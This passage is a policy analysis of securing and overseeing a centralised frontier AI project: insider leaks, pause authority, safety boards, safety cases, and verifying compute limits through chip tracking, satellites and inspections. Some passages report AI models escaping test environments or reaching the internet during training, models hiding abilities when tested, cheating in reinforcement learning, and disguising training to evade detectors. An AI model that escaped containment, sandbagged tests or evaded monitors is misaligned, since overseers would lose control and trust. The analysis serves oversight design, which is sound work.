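An insider already has permission to pass through many of these defences. Giving fewer people access can reduce this danger. If each person with access had a 0.2 percent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of a leak would be about 6 percent with 30 people and 86 percent with 1,000. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or would make the work impossible.

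General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, divided the work into compartments to limit what each worker knew, and most of the staff did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was more open because its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought the scientists had to discuss one another's work. At least three people there passed secrets to the Soviet Union: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and the machinist David Greenglass. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium bomb.

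Stricter compartments might have reduced what these men could give away, but Fuchs needed many of the secrets for his job. Fuchs was a communist, and Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Neither spied mainly for money, so a check for debts would not have exposed them. An exclusive AI project could give some of its own researchers a motive like Hall's.

Even with stolen bomb designs, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build factories, and it tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. A state that stole model weights and already had enough chips could start using the model almost immediately.

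AI companies may face the same kind of threat. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a company conference room. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that OpenAI found the device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television. The criminal complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

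Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, people often discussed research and product plans in the room where the device was reportedly found. Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, cited the case when he warned about espionage, but Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call it state-sponsored. The charge is an allegation and does not establish that anyone stole secrets or worked for a foreign government. But a hidden microphone could record a valuable method without any access to the computers that hold the model weights.

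The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments mean that a project must also contain its own systems. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as another kind of insider, one that might sabotage research or copy itself outside the facility. Many defences against spies would also help against such a model, but their first draft contains no measures designed only for this danger. Thiergart believes that containment could not hold a superintelligence forever but could give people time to find better solutions.

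### Whether one project is easier to secure than several

A merger would leave fewer security systems that could fail and, as Brundage points out, bring scattered security experts together. The merged project might also find it easier to give up customers than competing companies would, since they have to sell access to their models over the internet to pay their bills. Selling that access is the hardest practice to reconcile with Level 5 security.

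A single project would also be a more valuable target. Forethought expects it to attract stronger attacks sooner, leaving it less time to prepare. Centralizing would reduce the number of security systems, but a project bigger than all the companies it replaced combined would have more employees and buildings, which could give spies more ways in.

These effects could cancel out. If every serious attack has a 5 percent chance of success, a single project that faces three attacks a year has a 14 percent chance of losing its weights. If three equally secure projects face one attack each, the chance that at least one loses its weights is also 14 percent. If the three are less secure, and each attack has a 10 percent chance of success, that chance rises to 27 percent. The security case for a merger therefore depends on whether a government could protect several projects as well as one.

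The government could probably protect the hardware of two to five projects as well as it could protect that of one. Once a chipmaker has designed a secure chip, it can sell the chip to every project, and several projects can use the same building plans. Experienced security staff are harder to share. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, but its researchers say they are not experts on this. They add that the government could require high security and leave companies to pay for it, since companies would have a strong financial incentive to comply if they couldn't otherwise build the best models.

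The risk of sabotage is a reason to have several projects. A thief needs to breach only one project to steal a frontier model, but a saboteur who wants to stop a country's progress has to damage every leading project. With a 5 percent chance of success against each of three projects, the chance of stopping all three is 1 in 8,000 if the attacks are independent. The real chance would be higher because the projects would share suppliers and might all install the same faulty part, but a country with only one project would have no backup at all.

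Forethought thinks a merger would be more likely to keep weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project. Better security at a single project might therefore do more to prevent the spread of dangerous AI than to preserve the American lead.

### How more member states change the risk

An international project would have more employees than a national one, and it would rely on several governments to vet them. The Manhattan Project accepted Britain's assurance that its scientists were trustworthy, but Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with a British team, was a Soviet spy. An AI project would be safer if every member used the same vetting standard and could reject another member's candidates, though governments might be reluctant to share files on their own citizens.

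More sites also cause technical difficulties. In Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", half of the computing power would be outside the United States. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that anyone can secure long-distance connections against the most capable states. Their draft would require large data transfers between weight enclaves to be carried on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model in several countries. The partners might have to choose between spreading the data centres across countries and keeping training fast.

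Membership can also reduce the risk. A country that can already use the project's models has less reason to steal them, and its intelligence service may warn other members about spies. New members add the least danger if they can use the models and help oversee the project but don't receive the weights or learn how to train the models. Dividing the key to the weights among the members would also help.

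If China joined, the most capable likely thief would no longer be an outsider, but Chinese staff and officials would be inside the project. The project could then rely less on secrecy and would depend more on detecting secret work in member countries.

### What security costs

Strong security slows research. Scientists would have to wait for approval to run code near the model weights, and compartmentalization would keep them from learning ideas that could help their work. Thiergart thinks that the extreme compartmentalization common in secret US programmes would make AI companies too unproductive.

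If strict security slowed a project to three-quarters of its rival's speed, a 12-month lead would shrink to six months after two years. Even if the security stopped every theft, it would preserve more of the lead on average only if the project otherwise had a more than 50 percent chance of losing the whole lead to theft. A project might still accept the slowdown to keep a dangerous model from criminals. It could also limit the slowdown by preparing the buildings and chips early and introducing the strictest rules only when its models became dangerous enough, as the task force plans, but thieves could take valuable methods before then.

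Recruitment would also suffer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top levels of protection for methods to include limits on researchers' travel and communication. Thiergart doubts that many engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. She adds that AI companies employ many foreigners, some in posts that would be hard to fill, and that US security clearances take too long for the industry. A project restricted to American citizens would lose some of these workers and might drive them to rivals.

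The same rules would make it harder for outsiders to check the project's work. Under the draft standard, anyone without the highest clearance would need an escort at all times in the protected rooms. If the project decided who received that clearance, it could keep out its critics. An independent body could decide instead, and evaluators could be allowed to publish their conclusions as long as they revealed no weights or methods.

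## Safety checks and the authority to stop

Even if good security prevents theft, the project's own staff could still build a dangerous model and lose control of it. A monopoly removes one reason to hurry, the fear that a domestic competitor will get there first, but it does not prevent loss of control. The project would still have deadlines, leaders who had promised results and, unless it covered the whole world, foreign rivals.

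NASA had no American competitor in January 1986, when engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters advised against launching Challenger in cold weather. NASA had already postponed the flight several times, and its managers challenged the advice. The company's managers then overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission found that the officials who gave final approval did not know about the engineers' objections.

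An AI project could fail in the same two ways. The people in charge may not hear bad news, and the people who see the danger may be unable to stop the work. Hastings-Woodhouse describes seven safety features meant to reduce the dangers of a project run by the US government, but takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development.

- Information: staff must report certain findings and have protected ways to raise an alarm.
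- Pauses: staff and leaders can both stop a training run, and the project sets limits in advance beyond which it must stop.
- Board: independent experts have legal authority over the most dangerous steps.
- Audit and risk monitoring: one team checks the safety work, and another estimates the remaining risk.
- Intelligence and planning: an office separate from the developers tracks rivals and prepares for crises, such as the theft of model weights.
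- Verification: a separate research project develops ways to check that other countries are keeping an agreement.
- Automated research: the project limits how much of its work AI may do and how fast.

Hastings-Woodhouse sees one advantage in a single project: it could apply the same limits to all frontier work in the country.

### What staff must report

The people who work directly with a model will usually be the first to learn of a new danger. Hastings-Woodhouse would require them to report at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever effective compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a specified list.

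In 2025, OpenAI's rules called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it doubles about every four months, so quarterly reports would come slightly more often than the doublings. But if AI sped up research enough to fit the same growth into a month, effective compute would double about every ten days, and quarterly reports would come far too late. The list of abilities is included because a model may suddenly gain one between scheduled reports.

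The list has to be precise, unlike President Biden's reporting rules, which did not specify which tests companies had to run. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants staff to report an ability well before it becomes dangerous enough to require a pause. For example, they might have to report a model that helps trained biologists with one step in making a biological weapon, long before any model could guide an amateur through the whole process.

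For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a channel the US government has used since 1959 to alert the president and other top officials to immediate threats. In its first year, the channel cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified report she cites. The State Department holds regular drills in which it tries to deliver a message in under ten minutes.

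Other warnings come from slower disagreements about whether a practice is safe. Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power plants, can formally challenge a decision they consider unsafe. Three people, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, review the challenge, and the employee can appeal their decision. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adding a representative to argue the employee's case, so that the employee could remain anonymous.

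She also suggests stronger protection for whistleblowers. Current law covers contractors who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which is hard to prove for a kind of disaster that has never happened. A broader law would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

### A warning sign, hour by hour

Suppose a model in training tries to reach a computer outside its isolated network, and a junior engineer notices. Hastings-Woodhouse gives only rough deadlines, so the exact times below are invented.

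- **9:00** The engineer sees the attempt and calls the project's designated contact. No manager has to agree first.
- **9:05** The contact stops the run. Senior staff take turns in this post, and they have no dealings with the model while they hold it, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
- **10:00** The engineer sends a written justification to the audit and risk monitoring teams. A senior manager agrees to extend the pause beyond the first hour.
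- **13:00** The teams consider the threat credible and alert the board and a senior government official.
- **16:00** The board meets and keeps the run stopped. Before training can resume, the technical team must present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board must accept it.

The president could also order a halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis. The order would go through the same contact, because a data centre with no outside connection can't have a remote switch.

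The slowest steps in this timetable come after the run has stopped, so they delay the project without leaving a dangerous model running. These steps would not help if the model had already copied itself elsewhere.

Toyota gives its factory workers similar authority. Anyone on a production line who suspects a safety or quality problem can pull a cord to stop it. But a faulty part is usually easier to recognise than a dangerous model, so the engineer would more often have to act while unsure, and would need more protection from annoyed managers.

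Monitoring software might detect a problem before any engineer does. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet through a faulty network setting. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene. Most of the delay therefore comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do.

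### The board and its four checkpoints

Most of the board's work would be deciding whether a model may go on to its next stage. At each of four checkpoints, the technical team would have to present a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the method to other safety-critical industries. The table gives an example of what the team might have to show at each checkpoint.

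| Checkpoint | Next step | What the team might have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Start the main training run | The model is unlikely to become dangerous during training |
| After pre-training | Train the model further for particular skills | The abilities it already has are safe to build on |
| Before internal use | Let staff use it, for example in research | It won't escape or sabotage their work |
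| Before wider access | Connect it to new systems, data or chips | It couldn't do serious harm with them |

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the team, so the project would have to stop if it could not show that the next step was safe, even if nobody had found a specific danger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly expects reactor designers to show that a large meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set limits like this for AI.

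Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress give the board binding powers. Earlier bodies had less authority. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the first atomic bombs, but they were not full members. She considers the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board a better model. It can inspect nuclear weapons facilities and make recommendations, but the Department of Energy doesn't have to accept them.

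The president appoints up to five experts to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. If an AI board had the same membership and needed four votes to approve a step, members of the president's party couldn't approve it alone, and any two members could block it.

The board would judge only technical safety. It could stop a model, but it would not decide how to use one against a rival or how to negotiate during a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse admits, however, that safety decisions and strategic ones overlap. Board members who feared China might accept a risk they would otherwise reject.

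### Auditors and automated research

The internal auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. Ordinary government auditors may lack the technical knowledge for this, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one who oversaw reconstruction in Afghanistan.

The risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of each possible disaster at every checkpoint. It would have no say in whether to accept the risk, because people who want the project to continue have a reason to understate it. No reliable way to make such estimates exists yet, and experts disagree widely. The team's estimates might be most useful for showing whether the risk was rising from one model to the next.

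These checks depend on people keeping up with the research. If AI systems made research 30 times faster, a team of 20 reviewers would have to grow to 600 to check it as thoroughly, or else spend two minutes on work that used to get an hour. AI could help with the reviews, but people would then have to trust that AI.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a fixed limit on how much AI may speed up the project's research, and a board-approved plan specifying which decisions people must keep. A strict limit would put the project at a disadvantage if a foreign rival had none. Companies have not accepted outside control of this kind. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, OpenAI says no one should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement unless it is safe and people keep meaningful control. But the company's proposed standards would not automatically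 require approval for a model.

### False alarms and sabotage

If any engineer can stop a training run, some will do so by mistake. A project with 500 technical staff, each raising one false alarm every ten years, would have about 50 false alarms a year. It would lose about 0.6 percent of its training time if each alarm stopped the run for an hour, and about 14 percent if each stopped it for a day. The project could therefore tolerate many false alarms if it investigated them quickly, but it would have to make sure staff kept taking the alarms seriously.

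A less disruptive rule would let the work continue while someone investigates. OpenAI announced a rule like this in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its teams investigate a serious alert first and should pause the affected activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. How well such systems work is hard to judge because, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes, the company has not published how often it stops research jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

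A spy could also use the right to stop training to sabotage a project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers making staff request a pause instead, with a quick review of each request. This would be safe only if the danger developed more slowly than the review. Some researchers think an AI could improve itself to far beyond human level within hours or even minutes. She calls this speculative, but since no one has ruled it out, she regards an immediate right to stop as the most cautious choice. Requiring a senior manager to approve any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage a spy could do. Repeated stops would also attract attention, so a spy might do better by quietly corrupting the training data.

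The designated contact could be a more serious weakness. If the contact was asleep, intimidated or working for someone else, the engineer's warning might achieve nothing. A second contact would help, and so would software that stopped the run when nobody answered an alert.

### How much the board would know

The board would have to judge secret work mainly on information from the people who did it. A technical team that wanted to continue could choose which tests to run and which results to emphasise. Board members also couldn't discuss classified results with outside colleagues.

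Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving the board the same access to staff, data centres and information as on-site contractors have. The auditors could also tell the board what the technical team had left out. But board members would still need to know which questions to ask, and few people have the expertise. In a survey of 111 AI experts that she cites, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Many of the people who do have the expertise might already work for the project.

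A board with its own researchers would depend less on briefings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners, and nearly 3,000 employees help them check what reactor operators say. An AI board would need far fewer people because it would oversee only one project, but its staff should be able to run their own tests on the models.

Information about rivals is even harder to check. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. Separating the intelligence office from the developers, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would remove one reason to exaggerate China's progress. But the office would still report to a government that may have started the project to win a race.

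### How OpenAI's rules compare

OpenAI proposed a company version of some of these ideas in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards it for good results, which can teach it to cheat. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear reactors.

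卜 describes the main rules in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. After investigating a serious incident, the company publishes its findings.

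A rule that lets any one reviewer veto a run is stricter than a supermajority rule. Suppose each reviewer has a 50 percent chance of recognising a dangerous run and a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one. If they judge independently, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Chance of blocking a dangerous run | Chance of blocking a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five board members must approve | 50% | 1% |
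| Four of five board members must approve | 81% | 8% |
| Any one of three reviewers can veto | 88% | 27% |

But OpenAI's reviewers are senior colleagues who may think alike. If all three always reached the same conclusion, their chance of blocking a dangerous run would fall to 50 percent. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi wants the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so the decision does not rest with one level of management. He would also treat any attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it.

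*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) points out that the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee these decisions, and acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

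The biggest difference is who can change the rules. A government project could not weaken the legal powers of Hastings-Woodhouse's board without Congress, while OpenAI can rewrite its own procedures. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework left final decisions to management. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the framework also let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the change did not increase the overall risk.

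OpenAI says it had to pause training without knowing whether its competitors had comparable standards. The pause after the September breach lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the company's latest proposal, under which every developer would have to prove it had adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed capability level. OpenAI has not said who would enforce this or what governments would do. A single national project would remove the uncertainty about competitors' standards at home but not abroad.

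### If nobody can write an adequate safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets out three arguments a developer could make: that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that effective safeguards would prevent one, or that the system would not use its abilities to cause one. The first is the easiest to support with tests, but it no longer holds once models become capable enough. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so a safety case for that model would have to rely on its safeguards or its behaviour.

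Tests alone are unlikely to show that a model is safe. To be 95 percent confident that a model causes a disaster in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, a project would need about 30,000 test tasks without a disaster. That rate would still be far too high for a model that does millions of tasks a day. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can detect when they are being tested and may hide what they can do. Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear reactor meltdown partly from how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody can yet estimate an AI model's risk from its parts in this way. A thorough understanding of how models work inside, or a mathematical proof of safety, might eventually provide the missing evidence.

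Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that the project should insist on a convincing safety case. She thinks it may not be able to produce one for very advanced models, so pauses are likely. Her rules would delay AGI until researchers made the necessary breakthroughs, and she thinks the project should accept this. A government that wanted AGI quickly might refuse to adopt such rules, or might press the board to accept weaker evidence. Zvi doubts that even OpenAI's full list of measures would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, though he would still like the company to carry them out.

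A long pause would also use up the project's lead. If the lead ran out before the safety case was finished, the board would have to accept the risk or let China go first.

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for this situation is to tell China about the pause, give it verifiable evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty to stop such systems from spreading. The evidence would have to convince China without showing it how to build the dangerous model. The board could order a pause of a few weeks on its own, but to sustain one for years, the United States would probably need its rivals to stop as well, and a way to check that they had.

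## Detecting unauthorised projects above a size limit

A country that paused its frontier project would want proof that its rivals had paused too, and a government that merged its AI companies would want to know if anyone had started a new one. Most proposals define the forbidden project by its size. The main reason, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), is that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power, so controlling the hardware is a way to control the work. Inspectors can count the thousands of chips a developer needs before training can start, whereas algorithms and data fit on a portable drive and nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists.

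### From chips to compute

Training compute depends on four quantities:

compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If 1,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 percent utilisation, together they do 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second. They reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

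*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. Four set limits on training compute: *A Narrow Path*, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, a "pause button" plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The table compares their limits with those in government rules.

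| Training compute | Where the limit appears | What happens above it | Time for 1,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's draft agreement | Monitoring | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft agreement | Ban | 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Extra safety duties | 9.5 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | Licensing | 9.5 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban | 9.5 months |
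| 10^26 FLOP | Biden's 2023 order (revoked), California's 2025 law | Reporting and safety duties | 8 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | Ban | 79 years |

The limits differ by a factor of 1,000 because the bans have different aims. MIRI wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, and its limit is below the compute that outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. A limit of 10^27 would leave most of today's industry in place. The lower limit gives more protection but is much harder to enforce, since 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month.

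Some proposals also limit how fast a group of chips can work. *A Narrow Path* sets the limit at 10^19 operations a second, or about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and *Keep the Future Human* sets it at ten times that. MIRI would make owners register any group with more computing power than 16 H100s. A limit on speed is easier to check than one on total compute, because inspectors don't need to know how long the chips have been running.

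### Why a fixed limit stops working

If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 29 days to train on 1,000 chips today will need only 37 chips to train in the same time in three years. A year later it will need 12, below MIRI's registration limit. Faster chips would reduce the number further. Finke (2026) adds in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute limit would not pause AI development even if it were below what companies commonly use, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models.

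The parties could respond by lowering the limit, as MAGIC would have to, or by restricting research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check such restrictions, including a group meant to uncover secret projects. But research is harder to monitor than training, because a few people can do some of it with little equipment.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think no agreement could indefinitely prevent violations that use a given amount of compute. They would use verification to make sure governments understand each new ability and prepare defences before it spreads. On this view, the value of a size limit depends on what people do with the time it provides.

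### Later training and scattered chips

If a limit covers only the first stage of training, a developer could download a published model and use its own compute to make that model more capable. MIRI's draft therefore bans further training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its main limit. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for changes that increase a model's abilities, however much compute they take, and California adds the compute used in later training to the original total. A group of chips that only runs an existing model does no training, but it could still be used for dangerous research. If the chips were registered, inspectors would at least know about them.

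A developer could also spread training over many sites. Training normally uses thousands of chips in one place, which exchange results over very fast connections. In distributed training, small groups of chips in different places each work on part of the data and send one another updates over the internet. MIRI's draft had always forbidden this, but an inspector who found one small site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

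MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of this kind of cheating. In response, MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory per site, the memory of 16 H100s. Nvidia's older A100 can have as much memory as an H100 but is only about a third as fast, so the original rule would have allowed about 50 A100s at an unregistered site, while the new one allows 16.

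According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of cheating and requires five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician might report the network. MIRI thinks such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret. But the simulation extrapolates from small published experiments to a scale nobody has tried, and better methods of distributed training could make the network smaller and easier to hide.

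### What inspectors would have to do

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones that their owners have hidden, and making sure that known chips aren't used to break the rules. A government can do much of this at home by making cloud companies identify their customers and by checking sales records and electricity bills. In another country, it needs permission, spies or overhead imagery.

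A cheat will choose whichever method the inspectors are worst at detecting. If they would catch 95 percent of forbidden runs in registered data centres but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, a careful cheat will build a hidden one, and the system will have about a 30 percent chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues call this the "weak link". Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the size limit falls, because smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

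### Production and sales records

New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today. Secret factories cannot yet produce frontier chips. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few plants that make them.

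Records are less useful for chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably identify the owners of most of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even when the owner of a chip is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had identified data centres holding 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large ones and used only public sources.

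### Smuggled chips

Smuggling despite American export controls gives some idea of how many chips authorities can lose track of. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. A single project with that many chips could reach 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks.

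Investigators find some of this trade in customs and company records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough for fewer than 500 chips at $30,000 each. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and whose owners may have ties to China. Such records can expose a suspicious buyer, but they don't show where every chip went after the first sale.

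Weak enforcement makes smuggling easier. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, criticised US Commerce Department guidance that let companies that had bought controlled hardware without a licence keep using it until further notice. The guidance also did not mention any duty for chipmakers to check whether their products were going to Chinese subsidiaries in other countries.

The Chinese government has little reason to help enforce American controls, but it would have more reason to enforce an agreement it had signed. If it planned to cheat, though, it could help smugglers, and it would already have any chips that inspectors had missed.

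### Satellite images and electricity records

Large data centres can be recognised from space by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. Such a site usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out.

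The table combines their descriptions of such sites with the time each would take to reach two of the limits.

| Chips | Power | What an outsider might notice | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling equipment | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a small building | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
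| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 79 years |

In one test, a computer program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Satellites may therefore be good enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP against a project that isn't trying to hide, but they can't enforce MIRI's limit, which 1,000 chips can exceed in a month. The 10-megawatt figure comes from this single test, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

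Electricity records have a similar weakness, because aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily day and night, as data centres do. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to investigate one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much too.

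A determined state could disguise the cooling equipment, generate its own power or build underground. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site near the upper end of that range would be hard to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that the seabed could hold a project of 100,000 chips, but only under demanding conditions, and that a site in a mine would be much easier to maintain.

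### Inspections

Inspectors inside a data centre can compare the chips' serial numbers with the register and look for equipment that the owner hasn't declared. MIRI's draft lets the United States and China carry out random inspections as well as "challenge inspections" of sites they find suspicious. Inspections need no new technology and have a long record in nuclear arms control. But inspectors have to know which sites to visit, and seeing that the chips are registered reveals little about what they have been used for.

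The main obstacle is getting countries to agree to invasive checks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that their willingness may depend on how much they distrust one another and which AI risks worry them most. Finke points out that states accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, an unprecedented intrusion at the time, because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. Few governments have shown that they see AI as a comparable danger.

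Inspections also expose secrets. An essay in War on the Rocks uses the test case of an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every large training run in advance. It argues that each improvement in verification can make another problem worse. More access gives inspectors more valuable information, but restrictions that protect this information leave doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more access.

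### Devices that record what the chips do

Conventional inspections do not work well for software, so researchers have looked for ways to make the hardware keep a record. Yonadav Shavit made an influential proposal in his 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to check that it produced those weights.

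The inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of a country's registered chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip from the run (1 − 0.99^300). If the run used only 0.1 percent, the same chance would require a sample of about 3,000.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical methods:

- Security features on the chip. "Secure boot" lets a chip run only approved system software, which could log its activity. "Confidential Computing" lets an inspector run an agreed test on a secret model and see only the result.
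- Network taps. A device that both countries have examined copies the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner declared.
- Sensors. Power meters and similar instruments give an estimate of how much computing a site has done. If the declared work explains only 80 percent of it, the owner has to account for the rest.

The chip's own features could give inspectors the most detailed information, but they would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Taps and sensors can work with some existing chips. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried Confidential Computing in a pilot safety test with Anthropic, though Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

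A recent experiment is somewhat encouraging about using power meters to detect AI training. Training repeats similar steps, which can produce a regular pattern in a data centre's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested ways to hide this pattern from its own detector. The only method that made detection harder was varying the real work in each step. The best disguise escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result, so a 29-day run would take 56 days on the same chips. Someone else might still find a disguise that needs less extra compute.

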